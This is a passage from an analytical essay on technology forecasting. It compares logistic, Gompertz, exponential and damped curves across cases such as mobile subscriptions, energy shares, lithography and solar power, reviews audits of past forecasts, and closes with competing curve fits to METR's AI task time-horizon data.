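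### Ceilings that rise with the data

Marketing researchers noticed the same bias in the Bass model, the S-curve for the spread of new products. If *N* people have adopted a product and *m* eventually will, the model puts the number of new adopters each year at

(p + q·N/m) · (m − N),

where *p* measures how readily people adopt without prompting and *q* how strongly they imitate earlier adopters. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, took up a regularity in published studies: the estimated *m* was often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data.

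When the Bass model was refitted to twelve innovations as later observations were added, each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated market size, *m*, by about 5% on average. Fitting alone can produce this drift, because it also appeared in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right and *m* never changed. A real change in the market, such as population growth, could also cause it. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimate of *m* could be 20% too low. Making the model more flexible by adding constants did not help, and for six innovations it made the estimates drift more.

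However, a follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction reverses depending on the skew of the adoption curve.

Mobile phones in the United States show both the drift and the effect of the choice of curve. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, counted 5.3 million subscriptions in 1990, 34 million in 1995 and 109 million in 2000. Logistic and Gompertz curves each have three constants, so three counts determine either one. Each row of the table uses the count for the year shown and those from five and ten years earlier. Figures are in millions.

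| Last year of data | Subscriptions that year | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 109 | 163 | 836 |
| 2005 | 208 | 274 | 449 |
| 2010 | 296 | 376 | 459 |
| 2015 | 378 | 528 | 645 |

The two curves in the first row fit all eleven yearly counts from 1990 to 2000 equally well, each with a typical error of about 6%, but their ceilings differ by a factor of five.

For 2010, those two curves forecast 162 million and 370 million, which differ by a factor of 2.3, and the actual figure was in between. Refitting them with the 2005 count changes the logistic's 2010 forecast by a factor of 1.6 and the Gompertz's by 1.25, which gives a rough idea of the error within each type of curve. The difference between the curves is larger than either change, so by the report's criterion the choice of curve decided the forecast for 2010.

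The logistic ceilings were all too low. Subscriptions reached each of the first three within about five years and had passed the fourth by 2023, when CTIA counted 558 million. This was partly because the count came to include connected tablets, watches and cars as well as phones.

Epidemic forecasts show a similar split. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several curves on nine sets of Chinese case counts. The logistic curve underestimated the final number of infections every time, and the Gompertz curve overestimated it. The two curves could therefore serve as lower and upper bounds, but nine series from one country in one epidemic are weak evidence for a general rule.

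### A known ceiling and a broken trend

Forecasting market share seems to avoid the need to estimate a ceiling, because no share can exceed 100%. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry proposed that as a new technology replaces an old one, its share follows a logistic curve with that ceiling. The logarithm of f/(1 − f), where *f* is the new technology's share, then rises in a straight line over time. Cesare Marchetti applied the idea to the world's energy in 1977, and he and Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended it in 1979 at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. In their model each fuel gains share, levels off, and then loses share to the next one. They calculated the share of the fuel that is levelling off by subtracting the other fuels' shares from 100%.

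Lines set by a few constants fit more than a century of wood, coal, oil and gas use very well. Extended forward, they showed coal falling to about a tenth of the world's energy by 2000 and a few percent by the 2020s. They also showed gas supplying more than half in the early decades of this century, with nuclear power rising steadily to replace it later.

In 2023, coal supplied about 26% of the world's primary energy, gas 23%, oil 32% and nuclear power 4%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. Coal's share was close to what it had been when Marchetti and Nakicenovic published their forecast.

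Vaclav Smil, who has written widely on energy history, criticised the model in 2000 for treating the energy system as if no policy or event could influence it, and pointed to the forces that reshaped the system after the 1973 oil shock. Modis, who is sympathetic to the method, dates the first deviations from the model to the mid-1960s. Supporters expected the deviations to disappear, and IIASA kept the model unchanged as late as 2002. Modis now calls the old picture "unquestionably no longer valid".

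This forecast failed because the substitution stopped partway. Fisher and Pry had warned that this could happen where part of a market is locked in to the old technology. A wrong ceiling can't explain the failure, and under the criterion it doesn't count as a failure of curve choice either, since constant shares would have fitted the previous century badly.

Modis tried to repair the model by looking for combinations of energy sources that gave straight lines, and he paired coal with oil, and gas with hydroelectricity. He justified the pairs by how much each source pollutes, but a grouping chosen for its fit is poor evidence that the lines will continue. He forecast from the new lines that wind, solar and other modern renewables would overtake nuclear power in the 2030s and supply 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. In fact, they overtook it in 2019 and supplied about 8% by 2023.

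### Limits argued from physics

A forecaster who can't get the ceiling from the data can try to calculate it. Optical lithography, the chip-printing process that Rebecca Henderson studied, had an apparently firm limit, because a lens can't focus light to an arbitrarily small spot. The smallest feature it can print is

k₁ · λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Henderson's 1995 history recounts how experts repeatedly announced that the limit was near, and how the industry repeatedly passed it. Lenses and light-sensitive coatings improved more than the experts had allowed for, and the needs of chip makers changed.

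With typical values from the late 1970s (a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an NA of 0.28 and a k₁ of 0.8), the formula gives about 1,250 nanometres. Later machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres, put water between the lens and the chip to raise the NA to 1.35, and brought k₁ down to about 0.27, which gives 39 nanometres. None of the three numbers changed by more than a factor of five, but together the changes reduced the limit by a factor of 32.

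The formula was correct, but the forecasts failed because they treated its inputs as fixed. One input did have a fixed limit, as k₁ can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure of a regular pattern. Manufacturers got around that by exposing each layer several times, and later by switching to a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

Heat set a more lasting limit on the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second. Intel's fastest chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a growth rate of 0.37 a year. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned in 2001 that on current trends chips would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Chip makers had long offset the extra heat by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but below a certain voltage the transistors leaked too much current. Clock speeds stalled within a few years of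 his warning. Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in 2024, whereas exponential growth at the earlier rate would have brought it to about 6,000.

Gelsinger's argument identified a limit that would have been hard to estimate by fitting a curve, because growth had barely slowed when he made it. But the heat limit applied only to clock speed. Chip makers put several processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept growing. A forecaster who took the heat limit as a ceiling on computing would have made the same mistake as the engineer in the previous section who tracked one storage design.

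### Where S-curves forecast well

S-curves have a better record once growth has clearly slowed. Modis fitted a single logistic to world energy consumption since 1860, with the inflection point in 1997. For 2023 the curve gives about 14,200 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and the actual figure was about 14,800. The 4% miss is slightly outside the 90% range, but small enough for most purposes.

Taking the ceiling from outside the data also helps. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had guessed that mobile subscriptions would level off at one for each of the country's 281 million people. A logistic with that ceiling, drawn through the counts for 1995 and 2000, gives 210 million for 2005; the actual figure was 208 million. The logistic with a ceiling estimated from the data gave 154 million. For 2010 the assumed ceiling gives 262 million, which is 11% too low because many people had more than one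 subscription by then. One subscription per person is an easy guess in hindsight, but in 2000 a forecaster might as reasonably have assumed one per household.

In a 2021 study of wind and solar power, Aleh Cherp and colleagues estimated the fastest yearly growth instead of the ceiling. They fitted S-curves to each country's output and made the estimate only for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. The fastest growth is the slope at the curve's inflection point, and it depends much less on the type of curve than the ceiling does. In the mobile-phone data up to 2005, for example, the logistic and Gompertz ceilings differ by a factor of 1.6, but the curves' fastest growth is 21 million and 20 million subscriptions a year, respectively.

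Cherp and colleagues found that growth in onshore wind typically peaked at 0.8% of a country's electricity supply per year, and growth in solar at 0.6%. Peak growth was no faster in countries that started later. But half of the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C required solar to grow by more than 1.4% of the world's electricity supply per year, a rate the researchers concluded might be hard to achieve.

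World solar generation grew by 474 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of all electricity, according to the think tank Ember. Slopes fitted to earlier data had accurately measured growth up to that time, but they did not limit later growth. In Spain and Italy, solar growth stalled when governments cut subsidies in the early 2010s, then picked up again once panels had become much cheaper. An S-curve fitted during the stall would have matched the data well, but its ceiling would have been too low because the slowdown came from subsidy cuts, not a saturated market.

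## How often was the curve to blame, and which methods do better?

A few researchers have scored old forecasts in bulk, instead of collecting famous failures, to find what separated the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones. Their answers include the forecaster's assumptions, the general method and the lead time. None of them compared the accuracy of different curves, so the type of curve isn't among their answers.

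### Assumptions and methods

The best-known early audit is *Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978), in which the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of US national trends in population, economics, energy, transport and technology. He measured errors as percentages so that he could compare different methods over the same forecast period. The method made little difference. Accuracy depended mainly on what Ascher called core assumptions, the forecaster's basic view of the conditions in which the trend would develop. Almost any method gave a good forecast if these assumptions were right, but none did if they were wrong. Forecasters also kept using outdated assumptions, a habit he named "assumption drag".

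Different groups independently made nine forecasts of how many doctorates American universities would award in the 1970s. The forecasts were consistently too high, although one was quite accurate. *Predicting doctorate production in the U.S.A. Some lessons for long-range forecasters* (1990) traces the bias mainly to a shared assumption that students would keep pursuing doctorates at close to existing rates even as demand for graduates fell.

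Energy forecasters made a similar mistake. In the 1970s they published dozens of projections of American energy use in 2000. The actual figure, 105 exajoules, was at the very bottom of their range. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) attributes this to forecasters not foreseeing how much more efficiently the economy would use energy after the oil embargoes. It also describes a 1962 forecast in which the Atomic Energy Commission extended the historic growth of electricity demand to argue for nuclear power plants. That growth dropped to a few percent a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979.

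These results don't rule out the curve as a cause of error, because a curve is itself an assumption about how growth will change. Ascher compared broad approaches such as extrapolation, economic models and expert judgment. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed that demand would keep growing at its old rate, which amounts to choosing an exponential. Under Ascher's scheme, the resulting error would count as an error in assumptions. So would Hubbert's, although his came from the assumed total and not from the curve. We therefore can't tell from Ascher's finding whether the curve decided many of the forecasts or very few.

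### Success rates of 14% and 76%

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and two colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast predicted its accuracy. One of the colleagues, Carie Mullins, had described the data collection in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055.

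Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the predicted event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the forecast year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones, even though they were allowed larger errors.

Only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, mainly because they were better at predicting when an event would happen, though experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Extending an exponential past the point where growth slows should make forecasts too early, and assuming a limit that doesn't exist should make them too late. Either neither error was common or the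 two cancelled out.

A later audit reached a much more favourable result. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

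Differences in scoring could explain most of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2008 is outside their window of about 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. They did not try to count important technologies that nobody had forecast.

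Neither audit provides much evidence about curves. The military forecasts are statements such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", with no quantity to plot. The nine features in the study by Fye and colleagues include the general method but not the type of curve, so an exponential and a logistic would both count as quantitative.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) also found an advantage for computing. It reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright attributes this to the steady rate at which computers were already improving and getting cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This suggests that extrapolation works where a steady trend already exists.

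### Where the spread in solar scenarios comes from

Another approach is to ask why forecasts of the same quantity disagree. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, compiled 1,550 scenarios, 1,360 of them from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The highest had about a hundred times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the lowest.

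Researchers labelled each scenario with features such as the type of organisation behind it, the kind of model and the climate policy it assumed. A machine-learning program then used only these labels to predict which fifth of the range a scenario's growth rate fell in. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, according to pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021). Scenarios from outside the IPCC had on average 3.7 times as much solar capacity in 2050 as those from the IPCC.

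In the full set of scenarios, policy assumptions mattered most. Among the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC, which cover a wider range of growth, what the model included and who made it mattered most. In *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, a commentary on the study, Eker points out that only 116 of the 1,550 scenarios gave their cost assumptions, so the main analysis had to leave costs out.

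Two earlier results that the researchers quote come closer to separating the effect of a model's structure from that of its inputs. Within one energy model, changing the cost assumptions can more than double the projected solar output. Across several models with the same cost assumptions, differences in how they represent the power system change that output by about a factor of two. Structure and inputs therefore seem to matter about equally. But these are associations among scenarios, which Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine "are not predictions", so nobody can score them for accuracy. The analysis can help explain why modellers disagree, but it can't identify which modelling choices led to errors.

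### Could anyone count the curve's share?

None of these studies counts how often the curve decided a forecast, because none refitted rival curves to the data each forecaster had. Nagy and colleagues came closest by hindcasting cost data, but none of their formulas had a ceiling, so they did not test exponentials against S-curves.

Grading old forecasts also introduces its own biases. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied the record of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn little from it. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and many forecasts are too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. An audit has to drop the vague forecasts, and the rest may come from more careful forecasters or from fields with better data.

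It is also hard to know how difficult a forecast was. Muehlhauser lists a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high. But the concentration was already 327 in 1972, and a straight line through the previous ten years would have given about 353 for 2000, which is only slightly less accurate, at 5% too low.

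The same lack of a baseline weakens the finding that quantitative methods do best. People extrapolate where they have a long, steady series, and ask experts where they don't. So quantitative forecasts might be more accurate because their subjects are easier to predict. Muehlhauser notes that hardly any study of forecasting accuracy had a design that could rule this out.

Hindsight would particularly distort a count of curve failures, because someone who knows what happened can nearly always find a curve that would have predicted it, as a parabola did for the US population in 2000. Whoever does the count needs to list the rival curves before looking at the outcome. Hindsight makes it just as easy to blame an assumption, since every failed forecast must have assumed something false. Some forecasts also fail because people heed them. Craig and colleagues observe that a warning about energy demand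 can lead to changes that prevent that demand.

Ascher returned to these problems in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, where he wrote that a method may work well in one period and badly in the next, so even an honest track record is a limited guide. He added that agreement among forecasts doesn't make them reliable, because forecasters tend to share outlooks, methods and data.

### Letting the trend fade

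Forecasting competitions avoid some of these biases, because the organisers hold back the latest values and score every method on the same series. Spyros Makridakis ran the first of the M competitions in 1982 with 1,001 series, and the fourth, M4, used 100,000. Most came from business, finance, economics and demography. The table gives some results from M4, with errors shown as average percentages of the mean of the forecast and the actual value.

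| Method | Assumption about the trend | Error, yearly series | Error, all series |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, adjusted for seasons | None | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Simple smoothing | None, but averages recent values | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Full trend | Continues in a straight line | 16.4% | 13.8% |
| Damped trend | Fades | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Average of the three methods above | Mixed | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Winning entry | Learned from all the series | 13.2% | 11.4% |

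Continuing the latest trend in full was no better than forecasting no change at all, while letting it fade reduced the error. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie had proposed this method in 1985. A forecast *h* steps ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) · trend,

where *level* is the smoothed current value, *trend* is the current change per step, and the damping factor φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.9, the next step is 90% of the current one, the step after that 81%, and so on. Ten steps ahead, the forecast has added 5.9 times the current step instead of 10. However far ahead it looks, it never adds more than φ/(1 − φ), or 9 steps.

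Damping is also a choice of curve, because applying it to the logarithm of performance makes each year's growth rate a fixed fraction of the last, which is exactly how a Gompertz curve slows down. The damping factor sets the curve's ceiling. The next table shows its effect on a technology improving at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year, in multiples of today's performance.

| Damping factor | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Ceiling |
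|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 16 | 23 |
| 0.98 | 5.2 | 23 | 300 | 28 million |
| 1 (exponential) | 5.8 | 33 | 1,100 | None |

Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, who wrote a standard forecasting textbook, usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because smaller values damp the trend too strongly and larger ones are hard to tell from no damping. Estimating φ from data early in a technology's growth would be as hard as estimating a ceiling.

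Even a rough damping factor can help, though. An exponential drawn through solar installations in 2010 would have predicted eight times the roughly 600 gigawatts added in 2024. Damping its growth rate with a factor of 0.9 gives about 280 gigawatts, and 0.95 gives about 880, both much closer than the exponential or a flat line.

That is only one series, and its growth did slow. The M4 results may not hold for technology, because the yearly forecasts covered at most six years and most of the series had weaker trends than those for solar modules or transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records improved forecasts of technology costs, which suggests that those trends fade slowly, if at all. A damping factor estimated from sales figures would probably be too strong for them.

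### Choosing a curve by its forecasts

A forecaster who doubts that any one rule suits every technology can test several curves, usually with a small hindcast. The forecaster hides the last few observations, fits each curve to the rest, and keeps the one that comes closest to the hidden values. In 1993, Peg Young compared nine growth curves this way on a large collection of technological series. Different curves forecast best on different kinds of series, and Young used the results to propose a way of choosing a curve from the characteristics of the data before fitting any.

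Scoring many series together matters because a single series is usually too noisy to show which curve is better. In the first section's worked example, the true curve is a logistic. A forecaster with ten years of data could fit an exponential to the first seven and test it on the last three. With perfect measurements, the exponential would be only 3% too high at the end of the test. Yearly shocks of 10% would typically add up to about 17% over those three years, so the wrong curve could easily score better, even though the ten-year forecast depends on which curve is chosen.

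Held-out error can also miss a later bend, as Ascher warns. It is still better evidence than fit, and Epoch AI has since used it to compare curves for AI progress. It works best when the held-out period is as long as the forecast the user wants, but few technologies have enough data for that.

### Averaging the curves

In their 1998 study, Meade and Islam sorted 29 curves that other researchers had recommended for technology forecasting into three classes by when the inflection point comes. On their simulated series, they judged each candidate by its stability as well as its fit. They could identify the right class more easily than the right curve, so they combined the forecasts of several plausible curves instead of trying to find the single best one. The combinations tended to beat the individual curves in them.

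The M competitions also support combining forecasts. In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations. *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners, reports in the preview of its 77th issue that combinations also did well in VN1, a 2024 competition, though surprisingly few entrants beat a forecast of no change.

A little algebra explains why averaging helps. If two curves forecast *a* and *b*, and the true value is *y*, then

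((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½·[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] − ((a − b)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the expected squared error from picking one of the two curves at random, and the second term subtracts a quarter of the squared gap between them. The wider the gap, the more the average improves on a random pick, so averaging is most useful when the choice of curve decides the forecast. Three earlier examples show the effect.

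| Quantity | Lower curve | Higher curve | Average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population in 2000, millions | 185 (logistic) | 348 (cubic) | 267 | 281 |
| US mobile subscriptions in 2010, millions | 162 (logistic) | 370 (Gompertz) | 266 | 296 |
| World population in November 2026, billions | 13.7 (growth rate rises exponentially) | Infinite (hyperbolic) | Infinite | 8.3 |

In the first two rows, the actual figure fell between the two curves, and their average came within about 10% of it. In the last row both curves were too high, so no average of them could have been right. An average also hides how far apart the curves are. Someone planning a phone network in 2000 needed to know that both 162 million and 370 million subscriptions were plausible, not just that the average was 266 million.

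### How long will an unexplained trend last?

When nobody understands what drives a trend, its age may be the only clue to how long it will continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this idea into a rule in *Nature* in 1993. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that the timing of his visit was not special. There was then a 50% chance that he had visited during the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case it had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

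If a trend has lasted *a* years and the present is equally likely to be any point in its total life, the chance that it will last at least *x* more years is a/(a + x). This is because it will last that long only if the years so far make up at most that fraction of the total. Setting x equal to a gives one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again. Many people call this Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered.

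Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule to AI. He dates the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The rule gives a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance that the trend lasts at least two more years. He offers this as a default for people who reject every explicit model of AI progress.

The figure depends on Alexander's assumption that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a seven-year-old trend lasting until it is *T* years old is (7/T)^α. He says he doesn't know what that would mean for AI. Gott's rule is the case where α = 1, and other values give very different answers.

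| α | Chance of ending within two years | Median years left | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 | Infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 | Infinite |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Alexander also writes that, under the rule, a trend will last "on average" another seven years. Taken literally, that matches the row for α = 2, where the chance of the trend ending within two years is 40%. The 22% chance corresponds to a median of another seven years and an infinite average.

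The assumption that the present is a random moment is also doubtful, because forecasters study a trend when it has become impressive or when they suspect it is about to end. More seriously, the rule applies only when the forecaster knows nothing about how long such things last. The physicist Carlton Caves made this point with a list of 24 dogs. For each of the six oldest, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott's rule makes that an even chance, but Gott declined the bets. Alexander explains the rule with a geyser, but a regular geyser shows the same weakness. Old Faithful erupts roughly every hour and a half, so if 80 minutes have passed since the last eruption, the next is probably a few minutes away rather than another 80.

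For a technology, knowledge of this kind can raise or lower the estimate. Under Gott's rule, the chance that a trend will end in the next year falls as it ages, from 12.5% at age seven to about 5% at age 20. A trend that depends on rising spending may instead become more likely to end, because each further doubling costs more. Alexander reports that forecasters who model AI in detail expect the current growth in computing power to be sustainable for a few more years. If they are right, the chance of a slowdown within two years is lower than the rule's 22%, but the chance of one within seven could be higher than its 50%.

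The starting date is another choice. Counting from 2017, which Alexander also mentions, the chance of an end within two years falls to 18%. Someone who thought a new trend had begun two years ago would get 50%. The rule also treats the end as a single event, but growth in solar installations slowed gradually, so it would be hard to name the year the old trend ended.

Gott's rule rests on different reasoning from damping but can give almost the same central forecast. Suppose that a seven-year-old trend continues at full speed until it stops dead, with the rule setting the probability of when it stops. The expected growth over the next ten years is 7·ln(17/7), or 6.2 times the current yearly step, compared with 5.9 for a damped trend with φ at 0.9. But the rule also gives a 41% chance that the trend runs at full speed for all ten years, which a forecaster who reports only the damped curve leaves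 out.

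## Is the length of tasks AI can do growing exponentially?

METR's time horizon measures AI ability by the length of tasks AI can do, so it has no maximum. Scores on an ordinary test can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off. Forecasters have fitted exponential, logistic and several superexponential curves to METR's time horizons, and they disagree about which one the trend follows.

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do computing tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, and records how long the successful ones need. The model then attempts each task several times. It fails more often on longer tasks, and its time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to one half. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are several times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons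 of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and the first trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tested 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the horizons very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% range 166 to 240 days).

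They also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but both fitted poorly. They did not use a logistic curve because nothing in the data showed where it might flatten. They rejected a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, because the extra constant would probably overfit 12 data points. Their exponential, extended forward, reached tasks of 167 hours, a month of human work, around mid-2029. The 80% range was only about two years wide, but it left out any future change in the trend, which they considered a larger source of uncertainty.

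### A shrinking doubling time

The trend did speed up. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was well above their line and that the models of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, reports a doubling about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

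| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time, months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 | ×3.4 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 4.7 | ×5.9 |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 4.4 | ×6.5 |
| METR's January revision | 2024 and 2025 | 4 | ×8 |
| METR's January revision | 2025 | 3 | ×16 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Public models, to November 2026 | 3.6 | ×10 |

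An exponential has a single doubling time, so these estimates are hard to reconcile with one exponential running from 2019 to 2026. Growth since 2024 has been about twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the original trend. The data could fit one exponential followed by a steeper one, or a curve that keeps bending upwards. A third possibility, predicted in the forum post, is a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies can no longer rapidly expand the type of training behind the speed-up. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

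Measurement error could explain some of the differences between models, but probably not the speed-up. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says a single horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because it has only about 230 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks and about 7 hours on those METR had kept private. Such errors affect the trend less, because if the tasks are harder than METR thinks, every model's horizon shifts by a similar factor and the slope of the line stays the same.

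*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by varying the estimates of how long the tasks take people. This changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the slope of the trend would be wrong too.

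Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, going from about 9 minutes in November 2023 to 29 minutes in October 2024. The faster growth came mostly after that, in the harder range, so this difference in difficulty doesn't explain it.

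The trend applies mainly to tasks with answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that call for judgment in its November update, such as designing a new test of AI ability, and its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. Those estimates were converted from scores on a different index, which may explain part of the gap. A forecast that extends METR's trend is therefore about checkable computing tasks, whichever curve it uses.

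### A logistic with a ceiling of three and a half hours

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth, even in the short term. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Horizons were measured in minutes, so the curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes respectively.

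Most of that gap comes from how each group fitted its curve. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised them in minutes and then compared both curves in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two. That is ten times too high, but the error is only 0.3 minutes, and its square is 0.09. If the same curve is 10% too high for GPT-5, the error is about 14 minutes, and its square is nearly 190. Measured in minutes, the GPT-5 error therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the GPT-2 error. In logarithms, the GPT-2 error counts nearly 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

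METR's published horizons for the 15 models are enough to repeat the comparison between the exponential and the logistic. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the horizons has an average squared error of about 346 when measured in minutes, close to the figure Ge and colleagues report, and the four newest models account for 96% of that error. An exponential fitted directly to the minutes, as the logistic was, has an error of about 90. Fitting both curves to minutes therefore removes roughly four-fifths of the logistic's advantage.

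The logistic still fits the newest models better, but it fits the older ones badly. It puts GPT-2's horizon at less than a thousandth of a second, which is too low by a factor of more than 10,000. It puts the first GPT-4's horizon at about 16 seconds, though that model managed tasks of about five minutes.

Logarithms suit these data better because METR's measurement errors are proportional to the horizon. GPT-5's true horizon could plausibly be an hour shorter or two hours longer than measured, whereas the error on GPT-2 is a matter of seconds. Squaring the curve's misses in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors. A curve that passes within about five minutes of such points fits them more closely than their accuracy justifies.

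tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the leading models around June 2025. The logistic's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so it should be between three and four hours. Refitting the curve gives about three and a half. That is only slightly above the 2 hours 42 minutes of the last model in the data, the kind of underestimate that Modis warned about.

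The next table compares the refitted logistic, and the exponential fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons, with later models.

| Later measurement | Logistic | Exponential | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.8 hours | 2.2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 2.8 hours | About 12 hours |
| Longest horizon, November 2026 | 3.4 hours | 7.6 hours | 27 hours |

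METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues. On its own, that measurement was too uncertain to rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours. Opus 4.6 followed 11 days after the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the bottom of the range was above the ceiling.

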